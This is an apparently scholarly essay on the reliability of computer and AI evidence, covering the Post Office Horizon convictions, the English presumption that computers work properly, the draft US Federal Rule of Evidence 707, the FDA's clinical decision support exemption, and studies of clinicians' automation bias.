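Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters had to cover any shortfall it recorded. Elkington and the Law Gazette both report more than 900 convictions for theft, false accounting and similar offences between 1999 and 2015, most of them in cases that the Post Office itself brought.

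The "receipts and payments mismatch" bug shows how hard it was for defendants to challenge the computer evidence. The sub-postmaster's screen showed that the accounts balanced, while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which he was liable. He could not have discovered the discrepancy from anything visible in the branch. Remote users could also change branch data without his knowledge, and sub-postmasters who complained were told that nobody else was having such problems.

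The evidence came out through a civil claim, *Bates v Post Office*, in which a 2019 High Court judgment described Horizon's bugs in detail. The Court of Appeal relied heavily on that judgment in 2021 when it quashed 39 convictions in *R v Hamilton*. It upheld three others because Horizon data had not been essential to them. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without individual appeals.

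### Would section 69 have prevented them?

Many critics blame the presumption for the Horizon convictions, and the timing seems to support them, because section 69 was repealed at almost the same time as Horizon was introduced. The Ministry of Justice's January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, instead attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. Elkington agrees that proper disclosure could have prevented the miscarriages without any change to the presumption. She also thinks that section 69, as the House of Lords had interpreted it, would have made no difference.

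There is good evidence for her view of section 69. After *Shephard*, the Post Office would have needed only a witness who knew what Horizon was supposed to do and would say that it was doing it, and Fujitsu had such witnesses. A Fujitsu employee gave a statement in the *Bates* litigation, long after the repeal, that repeated the old section 69 formula almost word for word, including the assurance that the system had been operating properly. A certificate would probably have said the same. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in exchange for the Post Office dropping a theft charge, so no court tested the evidence against them.

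Some Post Office branches used an earlier accounting program, Capture, in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that convictions linked to Capture are unsafe, meaning that an appeal court should quash them. The Post Office was still resisting this in June 2026. If the group is right, section 69 failed to protect defendants from the same prosecutor, even when the program was much simpler.

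In *Munden*, by contrast, the prosecution collapsed because it had to support the bank's records and could not. Some Horizon cases might also have collapsed if the defendant had contested the certificate and the judge had insisted on a witness who knew the software's history, but it seems unlikely that this would have happened in most of the 900.

The presumption and the failure of disclosure are also more closely linked than the Ministry suggests. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must ask its supplier about faults, and will then hold documents that the law obliges him to disclose. Under the presumption, he can win without asking. This matters more for a prosecutor who would rather not find out about faults than for one determined to hide what he knows. The Ministry concedes in its press release that changing the presumption could put more onus on the party supplying the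 evidence. On balance, the presumption made the convictions easier to obtain, concealment did more to prevent them from being overturned, and restoring section 69 as the courts had come to interpret it would have helped only a few defendants.

### Proposals for a new rule

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and whether there were enough qualified experts to support a stricter rule. The Ministry wants any reform to cover only evidence "generated by software", including AI. Its examples are accounting programs such as Horizon, software that detects fraud or plagiarism, and automated reports based on entries in handheld devices. The presumption would still apply to evidence that a device has "merely captured or recorded", in which the Ministry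 includes text messages, emails, photographs, video, breathalyser readings and reports of a phone's contents.

Drawing a line makes sense because digital material now appears in a great many prosecutions, and courts could hear very few of them if every text message required evidence about the phone behind it. But this line is hard to defend. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor rather than recording a number that already exists. A better reason to trust it is that the Home Office approves each model before the police use it for evidence, which is a kind of validation. A photograph also stops being a mere recording once software fills in missing parts of the image, as Elkington notes some CCTV systems can. American rule-makers have also struggled to define AI evidence. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue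 instead that scrutiny should increase with a system's complexity, and regard both section 69 and the presumption as outdated for probabilistic AI.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had already proposed a rule that avoids the definition. They sent it to the Ministry in November 2020, at the Ministry's request, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The rule would apply whenever someone challenged computer evidence on reasonable grounds. The party relying on the evidence would first have to disclose the system's known bugs, its security processes, any relevant audits and evidence that its records were reliably managed. If the disclosure revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem could not have affected the evidence in the case.

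In the Horizon cases, the first stage would have required disclosure of Fujitsu's log of known errors. A sub-postmaster could then have learned that other branches also had unexplained shortfalls, the fact he most needed and would have struggled to discover himself. The proposal also adds little work, because nobody has to disclose anything about a text message that no one disputes. However, it depends on honest disclosure, and Marshall's group concedes that it might not have prevented the Post Office convictions. It also depends on what a judge accepts as reasonable grounds. If an unexplained shortfall is not enough, the defendant is no better off than under the current rule.

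Elkington would keep the presumption, make it a crime to withhold evidence gathered for a prosecution, and have judges warn juries about digital evidence much as they already do about eyewitnesses. The criminal penalty would address concealment, which the other proposals mostly don't. The warning seems less useful, because jurors who are told that software can be wrong still can't tell whether the software in their case was wrong.

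Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records an attempt in the House of Lords to overturn the presumption in both civil and criminal cases. In February 2026 peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases, according to JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity. A minister, Lord Stockwood, said that month that work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", as GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported. On 10 March, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one peer asked the government to pursue the matter through the rules of criminal and civil procedure and complained that the presumption would remain. In September the Ministry's page still promised a summary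 of the responses "in due course". As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of that summary, or of a government bill to replace the presumption.

### Giving the burden to the party with access

The strongest reason to put the burden on the organisation that runs or buys a system is that it can produce the evidence with less work and expense than a defendant can. In 1982 Alistair Kelman, a barrister, and Richard Sizer, a computing specialist, proposed seven statements that such an organisation might provide. These covered the qualifications of the person in charge, the system's components, their quality, testing, updates, security and the origin of the printout used in the case. An organisation could keep the first six on file and write only the last for each case. The Post Office could have used one such file, with updates, in hundreds of prosecutions, whereas each defendant would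 have had to investigate the system from scratch.

Moving the burden of proof achieves little unless the rule also says what the party bearing it must prove, and "operating properly" was a poor standard. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption fits the way software behaves. Large programs almost always contain faults, so it is more useful to ask how often they fail and in what circumstances. A judge who took "operating properly" literally would exclude evidence from nearly every large system, but after *Shephard* courts read it so loosely that they admitted evidence from all of them. For an AI system, even a complete list of known bugs would not be enough, because a neural network can give wrong answers when its code has no bugs. The party relying on the output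 would have to disclose test results for that kind of output.

The party offering computer evidence also does not always have access to the records needed to show that it is reliable. In *Munden* the bank held those records, and the prosecution, which had the burden of proof, rightly lost when the bank refused to help. An organisation that buys software can use the contract to require the supplier to hand over fault logs. The Post Office could have done this with Fujitsu, but a sub-postmaster never had that chance. Section 69 applied equally to a defendant who wanted, for example, to use a phone company's records to show that he was somewhere else. He could not vouch for the company's computers, just as the sub-postmasters could not investigate Horizon. A rule that only puts the burden on the party offering the evidence would exclude his records, so the rule also needs to require whoever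 holds the logs to produce them.

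## The draft US court rule on AI evidence

England's section 69 put the burden of proof on the party offering computer evidence but gave the courts a poor standard. Since 2023, the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on a rule for AI evidence that would set both the burden and the standard. The rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, is still a draft. The committee published the first version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after heavy criticism.

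### Evidence from a witness who only pressed the button

Suppose a police technician runs a still from a security camera through a facial recognition program, which returns the defendant's name. If the prosecution's expert relies on the match, Rule 702 requires the prosecution to show that the program is reliable and that the expert used it properly. If the technician just reports the name, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the technician has no opinion for the judge to examine. A party may even be able to submit the printout without a witness. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case with an AI diagnostic report stating that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

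Other rules do apply to the technician's match, but they are easy to satisfy. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", but the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the result accurate. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace a witness, much as it did under section 69. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for Rule 901(b)(9) to be abolished, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

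A party whose AI evidence would fail Rule 702 therefore has a reason to leave its expert at home. Rule 707 would remove that advantage by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output even when no expert presents it. (The committee deals with deepfakes in a separate draft, Rule 901(c), because they raise a question of authenticity and not of reliability.)

### The two versions

The committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes the version's main sentence, which covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The redraft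 keeps this requirement but changes most of the rest of the rule.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Product of "artificial intelligence", with a definition |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts open to judicial notice |
| Requirements | Cross-reference to Rule 702 | Written out, with the burden on the proponent |
| Expert | No requirement | Ordinarily required; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
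| Notice to the other side | In the committee's note only | Condition of admission |

Most people who commented on the first version thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover a fax or an email. The new definition, from a 2020 statute, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This may not narrow the rule much. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales makes predictions, and a breath-testing machine that prints "fail" arguably makes a decision, yet few people would call either one AI. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, said that many tools commonly used in court mix AI with other technology, and that her department has a different definition.

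Both versions also contain a better limit. They cover only evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it, and a judge can apply that test without deciding whether a program counts as AI. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee the example of Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. If someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns in the copy or infer who is close to whom, the tool is doing an analyst's work, and the court should examine its output as it would an analyst's opinion.

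Many commenters found the exemption for simple scientific instruments too vague, and the redraft replaces it with judicial notice. Courts take judicial notice of facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, and they already do this with distances from Google Maps. Shapiro thought judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has been involved with the rule from the start, expected that after a transition period judges would agree on which technologies qualify.

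The redraft puts the burden on the party offering the evidence but leaves out the words "more likely than not", which Rule 702 now contains. The committee's note states that standard, and the committee has also proposed an amendment to Rule 104(a) that would apply it wherever another rule sets no standard. If that amendment failed, some judges might again leave doubts about reliability to the jury.

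The committee also had to decide whether to require an expert. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, drafted three versions. One would always require an expert to satisfy the judge that the output is reliable. A stricter one would also require the expert to testify at trial, which would in effect merge Rule 707 into Rule 702. Members preferred a compromise in which the proponent ordinarily has to provide an expert, but the judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". Capra gave convincing validation studies as an example, and thought experts might become less necessary as the technology develops.

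Roth took the word "provide" to mean that an expert's affidavit could be enough. The expert might then persuade the judge before the trial and never appear in front of the jury, who would see only the output. The committee concedes in its note that the other side cannot cross-examine a machine. It suggests the judge warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The other side may also call its own expert, or show that the system has produced contradictory outputs.

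The proponent must give the opponent reasonable notice, or the evidence is inadmissible. An opponent may need weeks to find an expert and get access to the software, so without notice they often couldn't challenge the output effectively. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before the trial that he will need an expert.

### What the judge would examine

Each federal rule comes with a committee note that guides judges in applying it. The committee lists several things for a judge to consider in its draft note to Rule 707, and the facial recognition match illustrates what they involve.

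The training data should represent the population in the case. If the developer trained the program mostly on young white men and the defendant is an elderly Black woman, a high average accuracy may be a poor guide to the reliability of this match. The validation tests should also have used conditions similar enough to those of the case. A program that compares passport photographs almost perfectly may do badly with a dim picture taken from above. Larger searches also produce more false matches. Suppose the program wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. That error rate would be excellent for checking a traveller against a passport, but a search through a million photographs of innocent people would produce about ten false matches.

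The judge should also find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Ranson's Copilot calculations in *Weber* would have failed this test because he could not recall his prompt. Even a party who saved the prompt may be unable to reproduce the output if the developer has changed or withdrawn the model before trial.

The judge should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access it, for example through research licences. The opponent should also have received about as much information on how the system works as he would about a human expert's reasoning. A rule like this would have helped the Horizon sub-postmasters. But the draft does not require developers to disclose anything, so a defendant could have his own AI evidence excluded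 because an outside company refuses to help, as could happen under section 69.

The committee is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. According to the note, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The committee compares these systems with experts who rely on experience and must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion. The proponent can still succeed if an expert shows how the developer trained the system and other evidence, such as validation studies, establishes a low error rate.

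Read literally, this would exclude most modern AI unless it qualified under the committee's exception, which would become the normal route to admission. That may be a good thing, because a good test is usually better evidence than a good explanation. The defence in *Frye* had a clear explanation of its lie detector but no error rate. It would be simpler to tell judges to start with the test results and use an explanation mainly to decide whether those results apply to the case. The note also does not specify how low the error rate has to be.

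### The objections

Of the 59 written comments the committee received on the first version, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee also held two public hearings. At the first, according to Above the Law, lawyers for class-action plaintiffs and in-house lawyers for companies both objected, though the two groups seldom agree.

Several opponents think the rule is redundant. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a letter in which the Department of Justice used a diagram of the existing rules to argue that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose". The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Shapiro told the committee that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them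 control over how the parties present evidence.

Two rulings from 2024 seem to support them. In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in King County, Washington, the defendant said he had fired in self-defence outside a bar. His lawyers offered a phone video of the shooting that a video producer had sharpened with commercial AI software. The producer had no forensic training and did not know what footage the developer had used to train the software. A forensic analyst for the prosecution testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of what the jury would have seen. The judge, Leroy McCullough, applied the *Frye* test and excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. He also thought the video would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within a trial about the software.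 In *Weber*, the New York court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

Both judges dealt sensibly with weak AI evidence under existing law. But in both cases a witness presented the evidence as an expert, so Rule 707 would not have applied even in a federal court. The rulings show that existing law can work when there is an expert to question, but they reveal very little about cases where a technician presents a printout and there is no expert to question.

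A variation on *Puloka* comes closer to the gap. Suppose a friend of the defendant had run the same software, and the defence had offered the resulting video in a federal court with only the friend to testify about it. The judge could exclude the video as misleading, require an expert, or let the jury see it if the friend said that it matched what he remembered. Rule 707 would remove the last option, so it is not entirely redundant, although a careful judge would seldom need the rule. The defence might still argue that a video is not an opinion and so falls outside Rule 702. The better view is that each added pixel is an estimate of what was there, much like an expert's reconstruction, but neither version of the draft settles the point.

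The Department of Justice also thinks the rule is premature. Shapiro said the problem of AI evidence being used without an expert had not yet appeared in court. Owens replied that federal defenders are already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases, and some litigators warned that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value, according to Law360.

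A shortage of reported rulings is weak support for waiting. A judge writes no opinion about a printout if the defence lawyer does not know he can challenge it, or if the defendant pleads guilty because of it. The department is also a major user of forensic software, and the rule would add to its work. The Post Office made a similar complaint about section 69. That does not make the department wrong, but the department's assurance that all is well should not carry much weight on its own. The committee could reduce the uncertainty by asking defenders and prosecutors for a sample of recent cases with AI output in the file and counting how many had an expert.

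Another objection is that the rule would let in more bad evidence. Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a comment from a free-enterprise law firm and policy centre, supports the rule's aims but says its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others feared that the rule would open a path for AI evidence without an expert. A lawyer who would have hired an expert out of caution might read the first version and conclude that a study and a printout were enough. The committee replied in its note that it does not mean to encourage AI evidence in place of live experts, and the redraft ordinarily requires an expert. This largely meets the objection when the judge is deciding whether to admit the evidence, but it doesn't help jurors who then see a printout with nobody to question about it.

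Some critics objected to borrowing the language of Rule 702. Written testimony for the January hearing argued that judges should not have to translate a vocabulary made for human experts into one for models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Capra replied that an expert often presents AI output, so a separate test would subject the same testimony to two standards. His reply is convincing about the four requirements, but they are still difficult to translate, and most of the useful translation is in the note, which judges are not bound to follow.

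The last common complaint is cost. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists the burden on litigators among the concerns holding up the project. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to consider whether the draft would be workable for litigants and companies. The cost would weigh more heavily on a defendant like Puloka, who needs an expert for a single video, than on a prosecutor's office, which can reuse one validation study in many cases. The exception for other proof would help him if a good published study of the software existed. Otherwise the redraft would make his position worse, because it is stricter about experts than the first version.

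### Hearsay, Connecticut and Ontario

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, accepts that there is a gap but would fill it differently. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's article, forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*. Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally stop the officer from repeating it to prove that the defendant did it. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude them by default, but could admit some under the hearsay rule's many existing exceptions.

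The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule fits AI poorly, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This explains why the present rule doesn't cover AI, but it is a weak reason against extending it, since the lack of the usual safeguard makes it more important to look for another. Bellin's approach is attractive because every trial lawyer knows the hearsay rule, and because it would cover the officer's remark about ChatGPT without any argument over whether the remark resembles expert opinion.

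The success of Bellin's proposal depends on the exceptions to the hearsay rule. Rule 807 would suit AI quite well, since it admits a statement with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, taking into account any corroborating evidence. A proponent could offer a validation study or a check of the output. Other exceptions rest on assumptions about people. Courts admit what someone blurts out in shock because he has had no time to invent a lie, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a language model. The exception for business records looks more dangerous. If a bank's software flags suspicious payments every day, the bank could argue that the flags are routine records. Its opponent, who has no access to the system, would then have to show that they are untrustworthy, as under the English presumption. Bellin's proposal would therefore need its own list of which exceptions apply to AI.

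Bellin also notes that the states have reached no consensus. Connecticut has chosen a much simpler rule. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and people who represent themselves must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and that they can lose the case if they don't. This is an output check done by the person who wants to use the output. Anyone can look up a citation, so the rule should work well against invented ones, but it works badly for a facial recognition match, which a filer may have no independent way to verify.

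In Canada, Ontario has drafted rules for civil cases that cover disclosure more fully than Rule 707 does. According to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), when a party acknowledges that AI produced the evidence, the court may require details of the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and proof that it is valid and reliable. Judges would pay particular attention to unrepresentative samples and to discrimination prohibited by Ontario's human rights law. The evidence is presumptively inadmissible only when a court finds that a party offered it without disclosing that AI generated it.

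The draft is particularly good on prompts. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible, notes that asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues produces materially different results from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. A prompt may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, which legal privilege arguably protects, so the rule would not force anyone to disclose their prompts. But the judge may refuse to admit the output if the party keeps the prompt secret. This is a sensible use of the burden of proof, because a party cannot insist on both keeping its privilege and using the evidence. According to Wilbur, the committee had sent its amended rules to Ontario's attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026.

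### After the October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee agreed that the redraft was different enough to need a second round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. It decided to discuss Rule 707 and the deepfake rule together in the autumn, with one panel of AI specialists and another of criminal and civil litigators. U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the meeting for 15 October in Boston.

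As of early December, there is no public sign that the committee voted at that meeting to publish either rule. Law360 reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project and mentions the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. This suggests that the committee is more likely to shelve Rule 707 than to adopt it soon, but the article does not report a decision. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) included draft minutes of the previous autumn's meeting. If the committee includes them again this year, its account should appear in the papers for the 5 January 2027 meeting of the Standing Committee, the body above it.

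The Advisory Committee next meets on 14 April 2027. Proposed rules go out for comment each August and then need approval from both committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, after which Congress has time to intervene. Rule 707 could therefore take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. In the meantime, each federal judge can choose whether to require an expert for the technician's match or admit it without any evidence of the program's error rate.

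## Exempting tools whose advice a professional can check

Under the draft Rule 707, an expert would ordinarily have to satisfy a judge that an AI output is reliable. American law is less strict about much of the software that advises doctors. A company may sell it without showing the FDA any test results, as long as doctors can review the basis of the advice themselves. Relying on the doctor's check instead of premarket review is the main alternative to validation, and most promises to keep a "human in the loop" depend on the same idea.

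### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. It concerns clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in guidance dated 29 January 2026.

First, the software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors. It may use a single glucose result from a patient's record, but not the stream of readings from a continuous monitor. Second, it must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results, treatment guidelines and published studies. Third, it must offer recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing their judgement. Fourth, its developer must intend it to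 let the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion is a test of the developer's intent. The developer does not have to show that doctors actually review the advice or notice when it is wrong, although the FDA says that some developers may need to test usability. The agency mainly recommends disclosure. The developer should state the intended use, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, what data they are based on and how the software performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected inputs.

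A doctor who received all this would have something close to a validation report. But the guidance is not binding, nobody at the FDA has checked the studies, and the developer usually decides whether its own product qualifies for the exemption. That leaves the doctor to vet the tool, with far less time than an FDA reviewer would have. The burden of proof also shifts to the government, which can bring an exempt function back under regulation only after taking comments and finding that the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences".

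### What the FDA changed in 2026

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. According to the law firm Covington, critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with little basis in the statute. The agency revised the guidance without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size.

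The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device because it did not offer the doctor a list of options. The agency still thinks such software fails the third criterion, but will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The same policy now covers some risk scores, which the 2022 guidance had ruled out. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw this policy later, whereas software that meets all four criteria is exempt by statute.

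Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The condition is also close to circular, because to know that only one antibiotic suits a patient, someone must already know whether the software recommended the right one.

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions changed little in practice. The agency used to exclude time-critical software under the third criterion and now does so under the fourth, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry cannot review anything. It would leave alone a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explained in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the same program would fail the fourth criterion if it predicted trouble within 24 hours. The FDA has not said where between those two cases a decision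 stops being urgent.

The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. In 2022 it worried mainly about doctors seeing only one answer. It now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because it believes automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note from another law firm, objects that the FDA's only citation for this concern is a 2004 aerospace paper.

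The FDA recommends largely the same disclosures as before, but it now wants the level of detail to suit the user and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 disclosures virtually impossible to meet and welcome the change for companies that want to protect their algorithms. Doctors are more likely to read a short summary, but the company chooses what goes into it and may leave out the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

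### Three tools under the guidance

The sepsis alarm and the cancer program in the table below are the FDA's examples. The third tool is a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis after a doctor types in a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Criterion | Alarm that detects sepsis from patient records | Ranked list of cancer drugs, with the studies behind it | Chatbot that suggests a diagnosis |
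|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Met, until someone uploads a scan |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Met if it uses accepted sources |
| 3. Recommends without directing | Not met | Met | Met by a list; the FDA may overlook a single diagnosis |
| 4. Independent review | Not met | Met | Unclear |
| Result | Device | Exempt | Unclear |

The cancer program is exempt because it names the studies that best match the patient and supplies them in full. The FDA's nearly identical example, a program that ranks depression treatments, remains a device because it does neither. Its developer could escape regulation by adding the studies to the screen, without making the recommendations more accurate. The exemption is reasonable only if doctors who can see the studies catch the bad recommendations.

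The chatbot comes close to qualifying for the exemption. One of the FDA's examples of software it would leave alone offers several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the chatbot cites a guideline and matches it to the patient's results, its developer can argue that a doctor can review the basis for its advice. A developer who builds on a general language model will find it harder to describe the data behind a recommendation, since the model learned from an enormous amount of text. Users can also ask the chatbot questions that no exempt tool may answer, such as what to do for a patient who has just collapsed.

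Instructions to a model may not keep its advice within the exemption. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (2025) and found that both readily gave advice of the kind the FDA regulates, across a range of clinical scenarios. Both models are now old, so the finding doesn't establish how often current models do this, but it shows that a developer's stated intention can be a poor guide to what a general model will do.

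### What remains open

The FDA mentions AI techniques in the guidance only in passing, and Covington complains that the guidance does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper sorts tools by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under this scheme the FDA could require more of a chatbot that tells a doctor what to do than of one that only supplies information. But the discussion paper leaves out the threshold question of which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the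 FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

Companies have meanwhile designed their products to fit the gap. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". At the time of that report, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, whose training is supposed to make it safe. Patients lack that training, and a program built to tell them what their symptoms mean is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk software of this kind. Commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reports, because device law depends on what a company offers its product for. So a patient can get an answer from a general chatbot that nobody has reviewed for medical use, while a company that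 sold the same answer as a symptom checker might need the FDA's permission.

### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

The most direct recent test, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and gave them six invented cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. The suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases for the other. About 70 per cent of the physicians looked at the suggestions. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 per cent in the group whose suggestions included errors and 84.9 per cent in the other group, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

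The advice was wrong in only half the cases, and some physicians never looked at it, so reading a wrong suggestion probably lowered scores by more than the average gap of 11.6 points. However, the comparison group had correct advice, so the trial cannot show how either group would have done without advice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians choosing treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure were wrong 38 per cent of the time without AI. The 125 clinicians then randomly assigned to a system that gave inaccurate advice did significantly worse, with more unnecessary treatments and more missed ones. Another 134 used a version that could withhold its advice, and they were wrong 45 per cent of the time. The margins are wide (25 to 53 per cent without AI, 31 to 60 with the second system), so the size of the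 harm is uncertain. When the system withheld advice, clinicians were also more likely to leave a patient untreated, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as reassurance.

Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

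All these researchers planted many more errors than a good product would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more natural test, in which eight pathologists read the same cases with and without a model, at least four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 paired readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist using the model gave the same wrong answer, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist was also wrong without it. Only 12 readings, about 0.2 per cent of the total, went from right to wrong because the pathologist adopted the model's error.

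The harm was small mainly because the model was seldom wrong, so this is good evidence that an accurate model does little damage but much weaker evidence that pathologists catch its mistakes. At most 39 of the 120 were readings that the pathologist had got right alone, so the model's error replaced the correct reading in at least 12 of 39 cases, or about three in ten.

People may defer to advice in general, not only to advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate regardless of its label.

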